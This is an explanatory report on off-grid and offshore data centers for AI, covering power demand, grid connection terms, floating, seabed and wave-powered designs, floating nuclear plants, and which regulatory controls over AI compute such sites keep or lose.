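# Off-grid power for offshore and remote data centers, and the oversight it removes or keeps

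## What does it mean for a data center to leave the grid?

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly in data centers, and most data centers buy their electricity from a public network, the grid. Since 2024, a growing number of developers have planned to generate their own electricity on site, usually from natural gas, and some engineers and firms propose to put the whole facility on a barge, a platform or the seabed. These projects skip or postpone a grid connection, which a utility has to agree to and which the grid operator can, in some places, use to turn a large customer off.

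### Power, and what a data center does with it

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while a large AI center can exceed 100 MW, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. That is about one kilowatt, or a thousand watts, per household, so a megawatt supplies roughly a thousand homes and a gigawatt a large city. American homes use more. EPRI, the US Electric Power Research Institute, equates one nuclear plant with a million households using 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year each, or nearly 1.4 kilowatts. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* equates 1 GW with 1.887 million solar panels or 294 land-based wind turbines, all at maximum output. Panels produce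 nothing at night, so a data center that runs on them around the clock needs far more panels, plus batteries.

AI training is a difficult load for any power plant. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which compares grid and off-grid supply across the continental United States, sizes a facility with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at about 131 MW. Training one of the largest models can take months, with the servers drawing 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum on average. Demand is flat from hour to hour, but it can jump by thousands of watts per server within milliseconds, and it jumps on all the servers at once. An off-grid site has to absorb that strain alone, while on the grid many power plants share it.

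Not all of the electricity reaches the computers. In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for around 60 percent of demand in modern data centers, with storage and networking at about 5 percent each. Cooling takes anywhere from 7 percent at an efficient large site to over 30 percent at a poor one. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power of the facility ÷ power of its computing equipment

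Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power its computers use, so a perfect score is 1.0. The world average was about 1.58 in 2023 and Google's fleet averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026). A site whose computers need 100 MW would therefore draw 158 MW at the world average and 109 MW at Google's. PUE measures only overhead, so a site training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could have the same score as one rendering films.

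### Grid-connected, behind-the-meter, off-grid

An electricity meter sits where a customer's wires meet the grid's wires, and everything on the customer's side is "behind the meter". Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, complain that the industry uses "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" interchangeably. They write for SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that is bullish on on-site power, but on the vocabulary they are right, and for oversight the differences matter a good deal. There are three cases:

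- A *grid-connected* data center takes its power from the public network and keeps generators only for outages.
- A *behind-the-meter* data center with a grid connection runs partly or wholly on generators on its own side of the meter, and the wires to the grid remain.
- An *off-grid* data center has no connection to a public electricity network, for either main or backup supply.

"Behind-the-meter" on its own describes only where the generators are, so it applies to sites with or without a grid connection. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) uses "off-grid" in the headline and "behind-the-meter" in the text, and its count of plants mixes sites that will never have a grid connection with sites that will have one from the start.

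How much a behind-the-meter site depends on the grid varies with the size of its connection. Holbrook and colleagues consider a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW plant beside it. If the site may import 1,000 MW from the grid, it can keep running when the whole plant fails. If it may import only 250 MW, it must immediately find another 750 MW or shut down that much computing. Some sites may sell surplus power to the grid but not buy any. These sites are not off-grid, although they look self-sufficient, because they are still electrically part of the network and move with its frequency.

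"Islanded" is the word most likely to mislead, because sources use it differently. Holbrook and colleagues use it for a grid-connected site that has temporarily opened its breaker. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, uses it for sites with no grid connection at all. It finds two defining features in recent US legislation: the site is physically isolated from the power system, and it is largely or entirely exempt from economic regulation by the state utility commission. New Hampshire, Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah have passed laws with both features. Going off-grid thus changes a site's legal status as well as its wiring, though siting and air-quality rules may still apply.

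Leaving the grid may also be temporary. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the data firm Cleanview, lists two campuses that plan to have no utility connection, Joule in Utah and Monarch in West Virginia. Meta's site in El Paso is to run off-grid for five years and may then join the local network. Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's company xAI started on mobile gas turbines in 2024, has since connected to the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the same sequence, with a first phase off-grid, feasible in about 24 months if the developer orders equipment well, and a grid connection later. Developers who spoke to Latitude Media expect permanent isolation to remain a niche. Even if controls tied to the grid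 are only postponed, a data center could complete many training runs in five years off-grid, since each run lasts months.

### Why developers want their own power

Developers take data centers off the grid mostly to avoid waiting for a connection. Connecting a large user to the grid (interconnection) requires studies, a contract and often new lines or transformers. A data center takes one to three years to develop, while new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen, according to IEA figures in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026). Thomas reports that the wait for a connection in northern Virginia is now up to seven years, and that an AI data center earns 10 to 12 million dollars in revenue per megawatt per year. At that rate, a 100 MW site that stands idle for five years forgoes 5 to 6 billion dollars, which could pay for many generators, even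 inefficient ones.

Newkirk and colleagues quantified this reasoning by adding the value of the computing an owner forgoes while the power supply is being built to the ordinary lifetime cost of each unit of electricity. On ordinary cost alone, a self-contained direct-current system of solar panels and batteries is rarely the cheapest option. When lost computing is included, it is the cheapest of the options they modeled in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants can be built faster than they are now. The ranking depends heavily on the value of an hour of computing and on how long each option actually takes to build.

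Generating power on site may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues themselves cite waiting lists of four to seven years for gas turbines. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster at scale. It says a site that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. The IEA judges that most data centers still prefer the grid.

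Local opposition is a weaker reason to leave the grid than it seems. Residents object to data centers partly because they fear paying for new power lines through their bills. A site that builds its own supply can address that concern, but it also produces more noise and smoke, which residents object to as well. In July 2026, Axios reports, the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires already hung over the area. Neighbors complained of burning lungs. Distance from neighbors does reduce opposition, which favors building on empty land or at sea.

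Offshore data centers can also use cold seawater for cooling. Chin and colleagues cite Project Natick, a sealed capsule of servers that Microsoft ran on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland, with a PUE of about 1.07. That is far below the world average of 1.58 but only slightly below Google's 1.09 on land. Saving fresh water is a stronger reason to cool with seawater. A conventional site with cooling towers uses about 25 million liters a year per megawatt, while a seawater-cooled site uses almost none. Scarce land is another reason to build offshore in some places. Singapore paused approvals of new land-based data centers between 2019 and 2022.

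### Where such a site can be

An off-grid campus on land can be built wherever there is a fiber-optic line and either fuel or sun, and it stays under the ordinary law of the country, the state or province, and often the county. A barge moored in port is in a similar legal position because ports lie in internal waters, landward of the baseline from which countries measure their sea zones. The baseline normally follows the low-water mark along the coast, according to Tufts University's *Maritime Zones*. Distances from it are given in nautical miles, each about 1.15 land miles.

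GRID-Arendal's *Maritime Boundaries* describes the main divisions of the sea. The territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles from the baseline and is sovereign territory, although foreign ships may pass through. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond it, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. There the state on shore has only listed rights, chiefly over resources such as fish and oil. The high seas are the waters outside every state's zones. The *coastal state* is the state off whose shore a vessel or installation lies. The *flag state* is the state where a vessel is registered, and that state's law applies on board.

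Being at sea and being off-grid are separate matters. The Natick capsule lay on the seabed and took its electricity through a cable.

### What an outside control can do

Data centers are an attractive place for governments to start overseeing powerful AI. Overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs is called *compute governance* ("compute" is short for computing power). The fullest statement of the idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. A large cluster of them is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Chips also come from very few suppliers, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced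 ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use these properties to see who is building what, steer computing toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. They concede that the approach works poorly for small systems and for copies of a finished model, which can run on far less hardware than training required.

Electricity is one of the things a large cluster cannot run without. Dividing "oversight" into four functions makes it easier to judge whether a given control over electricity is useful for overseeing AI.

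1. *Permission.* Somebody outside the project can refuse it. A utility's consent to a connection is of this kind, and Fortune (2026) points out that behind-the-meter plants can go ahead without approval from utilities or grid operators.
2. *Information.* The control brings facts about the site to people outside it. Air permits often name the turbine models and their capacity, and Thomas used them to work out what developers were really installing.
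3. *Interruption.* Somebody can stop a site that is already running. Under a Texas law of 2025 the grid operator can disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.
4. *Delay.* The control costs the project time, whether or not anyone intends it to. AEP Ohio, a utility, signed no new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied the demand.

Sastry and colleagues would classify changing the pace of AI as a form of steering resources. This report lists delay separately because it so often arises without a decision about any particular project. AEP Ohio's pause, for example, held up good and bad proposals alike. In practice, a body can have one of these functions without the others. A grid operator can cut off a site without knowing what it computes, and a permit office can know a plant's exact capacity but have no power to switch it off.

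Governments have written a few controls specifically for AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the main ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, until another order revoked it in January 2025. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. None of these rules depends on where a data center gets its electricity, so leaving the grid does not change what they require on paper.

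The reporting rules rely on what developers say about themselves. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking the computing figures that companies report. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing rules were designed for training and typically assume nothing about inference, the running of finished models. Outside evidence would therefore be useful, and power consumption is an obvious candidate because every sizeable site uses power. Power readings can show that a site is big, but Ansari notes that they cannot on their own distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for the method.

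Most controls on a data center's power supply have purposes other than overseeing AI. Utility commissions watch prices, grid operators watch reliability, air regulators limit pollution, and nuclear inspectors check that fuel does not go into weapons. These officials can generally act only on the grounds the law provides, so a developer who meets the legal requirements gets approval regardless of what the chips will compute. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for OpenAI and one of the largest AI projects in the country, shows both the limits and the force of such controls. In April 2026, partly because of local opposition to the planned gas turbines and diesel generators, the developers replaced them with fuel cells, which Thomas says emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines. This addressed much of the pollution without changing the planned AI work. In July, the state's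 top land official, who had no power to rule on AI, rejected the pipeline that was to supply the fuel cells with gas. According to Axios, the rejection could contribute to a delay of years.

A site that makes its own power escapes the delay of the connection queue, which is the reason for leaving the grid. It is harder to say whether it also escapes the other three functions, permission, information and interruption, because each may persist through a gas permit, a reactor license, a ship's registration or a shipment of chips.

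## What floating and offshore data centers have been built or planned?

Whether those controls still work at sea depends on what developers build there, and so far they have built little. A handful of small sites operate on or under the water. One wave-powered vessel is about to leave port, and the other projects are still drawings, memoranda or engineering contracts. At the end of November 2026, Bloomberg reported that no large floating data center was operating anywhere (quoted in Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center*, 2026).

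### Barges that take their power from shore or from another ship

The best-documented floating data center sits on a converted barge in the San Joaquin River in California. The trade outlet DCD reported that Nautilus Data Technologies, a cooling company, fitted out a 1969 barge with computer halls and opened it at the Port of Stockton in 2021. Nautilus's *Stockton 1 Data Center* lists its computing capacity as 6.5 MW. A utility substation supplies the electricity, a fiber ring carries the data, and river water cools the servers. It is an ordinary grid-connected data center except for its cooling and its hull. The company needed approvals for water quality, air quality, wetlands and endangered species. According to DCD, Nautilus offered the data center for sale at $45 million, with tenants in 86 percent of it, and shelved its other barges unless a partner takes them over. The barge evidently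 worked, but Nautilus now concentrates on selling equipment.

Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has the largest project with a signed contract. Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) describes two 50 MW units that Samsung would build in Korea and moor near a riverbank in Texas, with a connection to the local grid. The developer, Mousterian, says in Pipeline's *M3, Samsung to Partner on First US Floating Data Center* (2026) that the 50 MW covers only computing equipment. Each unit would therefore draw somewhat more. The two firms signed an engineering contract in July 2026. They have not yet signed a construction contract, and Mousterian must find a tenant first. Samsung says it can deliver in about 12 months, a year faster than a comparable project on land.

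The floating project is still subject to the grid's rules. The Next Web noted that the governor of Texas paused new grid connections for data centers in the week of the signing. It understood that the first unit would sit beside a gas-fired plant in Houston, which might help the project through the review.

Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, wants to convert used vessels into floating data centers. It is working on one project with Kinetics, part of Karpowership, which operates power ships, or floating power plants that supply electricity to customers on land. Offshore Engineer's *MOL Teams Up with Kinetics for ‘World's First’ Floating Data Center* lists power ships, land grids, solar farms and offshore wind as possible power sources, so the same vessel could be off-grid in one port and grid-connected in another. The first deployment is planned for 2027. MOL also signed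 a memorandum with Hitachi in 2026 on converting second-hand ships. Marine Technology News' *MOL, Hitachi to Develop Floating Data Centers from Used Ships* (2026) reports that this plan is still at the feasibility-study stage, with Japan as the main market.

### Barges that carry or bring their own power plant

Seatrium, a Singapore shipyard group, has designed a 30 MW data center barge with generation on board. According to the trade magazine Offshore, the barge would have six 5 MW modules on a hull with no propulsion and would be moored at a jetty. Seatrium is also working on versions of 100 MW or more.

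Atomarine, a startup, proposes barges of 75 to 100 MW, each drawing power from a separate vessel alongside. The first power vessels would burn natural gas. A reactor ship would later take the same berth, so the energy source could change without any work on the computer halls. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* shows both stages in renderings under the heading "Nuclear data centers at sea", although the reactors would come later. It places the platforms in coastal waters with a connection to shore, but also advertises that standalone systems can go anywhere on Earth.

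A third proposal, Kraaken, would generate 100 MW from the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water. Its developer, Optimal Transit, assigns 60 MW to computing and 40 MW to customers on shore. Techstrong IT points out that this split leaves no power for the pumps or the planned desalination plant.

### What an approval in principle certifies

Seatrium and Samsung both advertise an "approval in principle" from a classification society, an organization that writes technical rules for ships and checks vessels against them. Despite its name, the approval is not a license. Insurers and flag states rely on classification societies' certificates. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and Bureau Veritas are two of the largest societies.

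A classification society gives an approval in principle early, once it has found a concept feasible under its rules. For Seatrium's barge, Bureau Veritas reviewed the general layout, cooling water flow, preliminary stability, marine systems and main safety questions, according to MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026). A detailed review comes later. ABS (2026) announced in August that it would now review Samsung's 50 MW design, which already had an approval in principle, against its class rules and the regulations of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. It gave the 200 MW design an approval in principle at the same time.

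Press reports have overstated this. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) said that ABS had approved the 50 MW design, when ABS had only agreed to review it. The headline of TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026) called the earlier step "regulatory approval". An approval in principle does not give anyone the right to moor a barge, connect it to a grid or discharge warm water from it. It also does not govern what the computers do. As a control on AI, it provides only a little information, mainly that a design exists and how big it is.

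### Wind power and the seabed

Aikido Technologies' AO60DC combines a 15 to 18 MW floating wind turbine and 10 to 12 MW of computing in one steel structure. w.media's *Aikido unveils AO60DC floating offshore AI compute and wind platform* (2026) reports that the turbine and batteries would supply most of the power, with the grid supplying the rest, mainly in summer or when demand is high. The platform needs the grid because wind varies, so the turbine's average output would be lower than the data center's demand. Chin and colleagues put the capacity factor of offshore wind, its average output divided by its maximum, at 40 to 55 percent, which means a 15 MW turbine would average 6 to 8.25 MW. Ten megawatts of computing would need up to 10.8 MW, including the 8 percent overhead that Aikido expects at most. The turbine would cover 56 to 76 percent of that, and batteries can store energy for later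 but cannot make up the shortfall. Aikido planned a test unit in Norway for 2026 and a first commercial unit in the United Kingdom for 2028.

China has built data centers on the seabed. A $226 million wind-powered underwater center in Shanghai began full commercial operation in May 2026, according to Techstrong IT, which does not give its capacity or explain what powers the servers when the wind drops. An earlier site off Hainan started in 2023 with one module submerged 30 to 40 meters deep. Chin and colleagues report that cables from shore carry the site's power and data.

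### Waves, and how an untethered node works

The US company Panthalassa has the design least like a land-based data center. It builds "nodes", steel vessels that drift without an anchor or cable, make electricity from waves and use all of it on board. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reported on December 4, 2026 that the latest prototype, Ocean-3, was at its last stop before going to sea. Ocean-3 is 170 feet long and generates about 30 kilowatts.

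1. Waves move the vessel, and the motion draws seawater up a long hollow tube into a reservoir.
2. The water runs out through a turbine, which spins a generator, as in a hydroelectric dam.
3. The electricity goes directly to AI chips on board.
4. The chips' heat passes into the surrounding sea.
5. Questions from users arrive by satellite. The chips run a finished model and return the answers as tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.

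The waves also propel and steer the node, so it can stay within a chosen area (Turoczy, *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*, 2026). Panthalassa describes its product as inference tokens sent ashore by satellite (company statement in InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів*, 2026).

Ocean-3's 30 kilowatts could run only about 23 GPUs, at the 1.31 kilowatts per GPU of Newkirk and colleagues' model site. Ocean-4, which Panthalassa plans to sell from 2027, would generate 200 kilowatts, enough for about 150. Investors are betting that the company can build many nodes. It raised $140 million in spring 2026 and another $250 million by December. In November it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, which OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes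 as the company's first attempt at an assembly line. One investor, Clay Dumas, told the Wall Street Journal that the question is "Can we build a bigger factory?" and that land, permits and the connection queue no longer limit the pace of expansion.

Mocean Energy, in Scotland, is at an earlier stage. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mocean's trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts over 13 months at sea, ending in spring 2024. The company now wants about 500 kilowatts per node, which it hopes to reach by adding solar panels to the wave generator, with batteries for calm and cloudy spells. It plans a demonstrator and early commercial units from 2030. Its target of a gigawatt within five years would take 2,000 such nodes.

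Other proposals are even newer. In October 2026, Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum Holdings signed a nonbinding letter to explore putting AI equipment on power buoys. DeepGreen Holdings has applied for US federal permits to study tide-powered underwater data centers in Maine and Alaska.

### Why a satellite link suits answers better than training

A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so a satellite link of one gigabit per second, for example, could carry some 40,000 such answers every second, far more than the chips on one node could generate. Operators can load the model before the node leaves port, so the link doesn't have to carry it.

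Training a large model across many nodes is much harder. The usual methods divide the work among thousands of chips, which must combine their results every few seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, one full set of updates is two terabytes and would occupy the same link for almost four and a half hours. Methods that combine results less often reduce the traffic, and a single node could train a small model by itself. But in a frontier run spread over drifting nodes, the chips would be idle most of the time, waiting for updates. Mocean accordingly describes its nodes as mainly for inference.

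Chin and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with training offshore and time-critical work near the users, because a training run tolerates delays of up to 100 milliseconds. This reasoning holds for a site with all its chips in one place and a fiber cable to land, such as a large barge in port. On a satellite-linked node, the difficulty is the volume of data that training has to move, and tolerating delays does not reduce it. The barges could therefore in principle train large models, but the wave nodes will mostly answer queries, which existing AI rules tend not to cover.

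### How many are off-grid, and how many are far from shore

The table covers the designs that are described in enough detail to compare. It adds a floating center that the infrastructure company Keppel is building in Singapore, and a small trial in Yokohama harbor announced in NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025).

| Design | Size | Power | Location and link to shore | Off-grid? | Status, December 2026 |
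|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | 6.5 MW | Utility | River port; power line and fiber | No | Open since 2021 |
| Hainan | Not given | Shore supply | Seabed; power and data cable | No | First module in 2023 |
| Shanghai | Not given | Wind | Underwater; link not given | Unclear | Fully operating since May |
| Keppel, Singapore | Not given | Not given | Singapore | Unclear | Under construction for 2028 |
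| Samsung, Texas | 2 × 50 MW | Local grid | Riverbank | No | Engineering contract, no tenant |
| Samsung, larger design | 200 MW | Not given | Sheltered water, no site yet | Unclear | Approval in principle |
| MOL and Kinetics | Not given | Power ship, grid or other | Port | Depends on the site | Memorandum, target 2027 |
| NYK, Yokohama | Not given | Solar and batteries | Pier | Yes, as planned | Memorandum (2025) |
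| Seatrium | 30 MW | On board | Jetty | Yes, as planned | Approval in principle |
| Atomarine | 75–100 MW per barge | Gas ship, later a reactor | Coastal waters; connected to shore | Yes, as planned | Renderings |
| Aikido AO60DC | 10–12 MW | Wind, batteries, grid | Offshore, in national waters | No | Test unit in development |
| Kraaken | 60 MW | Ocean heat | Offshore mooring; exports power | No | Proposal |
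| Mocean | 0.5–1 MW per node | Waves, solar, batteries | Offshore; satellite | Yes, as planned | Design, from 2030 |
| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | 0.03 MW | Waves | Open Pacific; satellite | Yes | Built, about to launch |

Five of the fourteen would be strictly off-grid, and Ocean-3 is the only one of them known to have been built. Ten are meant for rivers, harbors or coastal waters. Aikido, Kraaken and Mocean could operate on either side of the 12-mile limit of the territorial sea. Only Panthalassa clearly intends to operate beyond it, with nodes floating hundreds of miles out.

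The larger designs are planned for sites closer to shore. Samsung's 200 MW design could hold more than the 100,000 GPUs in Newkirk and colleagues' model site, but it is meant for rivers and water behind breakwaters, where a government can reach the barge from the bank. The vessel bound for the open ocean could run about two dozen GPUs.

### Can the equipment survive, and who repairs it?

Offshore data centers have to withstand corrosion, marine growth and storms. Panthalassa says its nodes have no structural moving parts, which should make them durable and cheap to build. The turbine still turns, however, and a simpler machine does not stop barnacles from growing on the hull. Mocean has better evidence on storms, because its trial unit kept generating in waves up to 40 feet high, although output fell in smaller seas. The 10-kilowatt generator's survival for 13 months is encouraging, but it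 does not establish that a structure with fifty times the output, full of expensive chips, will also survive. Samsung chose inland waterways instead, partly to reduce the risk from hurricanes.

The best evidence on server reliability comes from Project Natick, Microsoft's seabed capsule. Its 864 servers ran for 26 months in a nitrogen atmosphere and failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable machines on land. The capsule drew its power through a cable, so the trial did not test off-grid supply. Nobody could repair anything inside it, and Chin and colleagues note that an unplanned failure in a sealed capsule can mean raising the whole capsule with specialist vessels over several days. According to PierNext's *Marine data centers*, Microsoft ended the project in 2024 and had always regarded it as a time-limited experiment.

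Developers of floating designs say they can handle repairs. Mocean would tow one node in for maintenance or new chips while the others keep working. Aikido would use the vessels that already service offshore wind farms and keep staff on board for several days at a time. Both plans are plausible near a coast with a marine industry, but each visit takes much longer hundreds of miles out. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, even if nothing breaks.

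Sites close enough to shore for a cable have a different problem. Laying a subsea cable can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven, Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy institute at the University of Victoria in Canada, told the Wall Street Journal. Mooring at a quay avoids both problems. In October 2026 the NYK group behind the Yokohama trial presented a design for barges moored at existing port quays. The group sees the design as a step toward sites farther out, where access, telecommunications and independent power remain significant obstacles, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026).

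## What can floating nuclear power plants supply?

Several developers hope to power data center barges at quays with a nuclear reactor on the same hull or on a vessel alongside. The only floating nuclear power plant in operation is the *Akademik Lomonosov* in the Russian Arctic, and none of its customers is a data center. It can supply at most about 70 MW, roughly half of what the 100,000-GPU site modeled by Newkirk and colleagues would need.

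### How a reactor works on a barge

*Facilitating Global Deployment of Floating Nuclear Power Plants* (Izmaylov, 2025) defines a floating nuclear power plant as a vessel without its own propulsion that carries a reactor and produces electricity or heat, with support from equipment and buildings on shore. The definition excludes nuclear submarines and icebreakers, although most floating plants are designed to use reactor designs from these vessels.

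Floating nuclear power plants usually use pressurized water reactors. Uranium atoms split inside the fuel and heat the water around it, which is under enough pressure to stay liquid. This hot water passes through a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop. The steam spins a turbine that drives an electrical generator, and seawater in its own pipes cools the steam back into water. A cable carries the electricity to a substation on shore or directly to a customer.

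Reactors have separate power ratings for heat and electricity because only part of the heat becomes electricity. Each reactor on the *Lomonosov* produces 150 MW of heat and turns about 23 percent of it into electricity, or 35 MW. The remaining heat warms buildings or goes into the sea.

A shipyard builds the plant, and tugs tow it to its berth. Operators of land-based reactors typically replace part of the fuel every 12 to 18 months. Crews of marine reactors replace the whole core but do so less often, every three years on the *Lomonosov* and every seven on Russia's newest icebreakers, according to World Nuclear News' *First reactor unit launched on Chukotka icebreaker* (2026). Izmaylov suggests towing future plants back to a central yard for refueling, which would spare the host country the work but leave the customer without power unless another barge took over.

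### Two American attempts

The US Army built the first floating nuclear plant by installing a reactor in a surplus Second World War cargo ship, which it renamed *Sturgis*. The reactor supplied 10 MW to the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1976, and the Army removed its fuel in 1977.

The second attempt was more than a hundred times as large. In the 1970s, the reactor maker Westinghouse and the conglomerate Tenneco set up Offshore Power Systems to mass-produce floating plants at a factory in Florida. A New Jersey utility ordered two, of about 1,150 MW each, for a site off the state's coast. A drawing in Environmental History Now's *The Return to Offshore* (2026) shows both plants inside a breakwater, on a structure seven football fields long. The utility canceled the order in 1978, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than it had expected, and Offshore Power Systems never delivered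 a plant.

### The *Akademik Lomonosov*

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, planned to build the *Lomonosov* in four years but took 13, according to Digges (2026) in *Floating nuclear power was a Russian curiosity*, written for the environmental group Bellona. Delivery was first planned for 2010. After a change of shipyard, the government promised operation by October 2016, according to Power Magazine's *Russia Sees Floating Nuclear Power Plant Costs Balloon*. The plant first sent power ashore in December 2019 and entered commercial operation in May 2020.

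The budget rose from 9 billion rubles in 2006 to 37 billion in 2015, or about $740 million at the exchange rate Bellona (2015) used. That is more than $10 million per megawatt. The final cost may have been higher, because the 2015 budget was set four years before the plant started.

The *Lomonosov* is moored at Pevek, a town of about 5,000 people, and feeds a grid that has no connection to the rest of Russia. Its other customers include gold mines and the Baimskaya ore zone, where a large copper mine is under development. It also heats the town, but supplying as much heat as it can reduces its electrical output from 70 MW to about 44 MW, according to Rosatom's *World’s only operational floating nuclear power plant generates 978 Million kWh*.

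The plant has produced far less electricity than it could. Rosatom gives its design output as 429 million kilowatt-hours a year, but the highest annual output Rosatom reports for the plant's first five years is 250 million, in 2024. The World Nuclear Association puts the capacity factor up to the end of 2024 at 36 percent for the first reactor (*Akademik Lomonosov 1*) and 28 percent for the second (*Akademik Lomonosov 2*). The world average for nuclear plants was 83.7 percent in 2025, according to the association's *Executive Summary* (2026).

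Pevek's small size explains only part of the floating plant's low output. In 2020, the first reactor was available for 90 percent of its possible output but supplied 29 percent, mainly because Pevek had few customers for the rest. In 2023, when the crew refueled it for the first time, it was available for only 33 percent and supplied 27 percent. Over the whole period, the two reactors were available for 65 and 61 percent of their possible output. A data center could have used the surplus, but even if the plant had sold every available kilowatt-hour, it would have averaged about 40 MW after its own consumption.

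Refueling explains part of the lost time. The crew replaced the first reactor's core in 2023 and the second's in late 2024. Fresh fuel for the next round arrived in August 2026, and Nilsen (2026), in *New batch of uranium fuel shipped along Russia's Northern Sea Route*, expects the second reactor to be refueled by the end of 2027. The used fuel stays on board, first under water and later in dry storage, until a ship takes it to Murmansk. The Russian news agency Prime reported in November 2026 that Rosatom's fuel division is designing cores that would yield almost one and a half times as much energy, with delivery planned for 2029 and 2030. These cores should last longer and so require fewer shutdowns, but they would not make the reactors more powerful.

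### Russia's next barges

Rosatom's next floating plants are for the Baimsky copper mine, also in Chukotka, which needs around 300 MW. World Nuclear News' *Second reactor manufactured for floating nuclear plant* (2026) describes three working barges and a fourth as backup during refueling and maintenance. Each will have two 58 MW reactors of the RITM-200 family, which Rosatom developed for icebreakers. The spare barge is a sensible answer to the *Lomonosov*'s outages, but an expensive one, because a customer who needs constant power has to pay for four plants to use three. A data center without a grid connection would also have to choose between paying for a spare and accepting outages.

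This project is well ahead of every other one. Eight reactors of the same family already run on four icebreakers, and the factory finished both reactors for the first barge in 2026. The hulls have been harder to get. Russian yards had no room to build the first two on schedule, Digges reports, so Rosatom ordered them from Wison, a Chinese shipyard. The first arrived in St. Petersburg in spring 2026. World Nuclear Association's *Russia* dates the start of construction to August 2022. After four years, the time Rosatom once allowed for building the entire *Lomonosov*, the first barge is ready for workers to install its reactors.

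Rosatom offers barges for export with a capacity of at least 100 MW and a service life of up to 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Floating nuclear power plant 'has boosted air quality'* (2026). In October 2026 it signed an agreement with an Indonesian company to supply an island in the east of the country. It is also considering a new factory in Murmansk to build floating plants.

China has been building hulls for Russia but has no floating plant of its own in operation. China General Nuclear, a state company, announced in 2016 that it was starting work on a 60 MW design, the ACPR50S, and aimed to finish it by 2020.

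### The Western proposals

Core Power, a British company, has made the proposal most closely tied to AI. It wants to dock a 300 MW floating plant at a US naval facility, in a consortium with the reactor developer TerraPower, the French fuel company Orano, and Japanese and Korean shipbuilders. The Maritime Executive's *UK Consortium Proposes Floating Nuclear Plant for U.S. Military* (2026) reports that the plant could power a data center directly from the dockside or supply the grid, and could move elsewhere once the local grid could meet demand. Core Power hopes the Pentagon's own nuclear rules would let it start sooner than civilian licensing would. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's response was unclear.

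Bluecore Energy, founded in January 2026, is much smaller but has some hardware. It is designing a 10 MW water-cooled reactor for barges at the Port of Long Beach in California. It has acquired its first barge there and is testing controls and sensors on a reactor module without fuel (Schuler, 2026, *Bluecore Advances Floating Nuclear Power Project at Port of Long Beach*). It has raised $60 million and bought some low-enriched uranium. Its founder, Kofi Asante, says the barges could sit miles offshore and send power ashore through a subsea cable (Blum, 2026, *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers*). Newkirk and colleagues' model site would need fourteen of these reactors, not counting spares. The port's chief executive calls the technology "years away from becoming a reality", and California has banned new nuclear plants since 1976.

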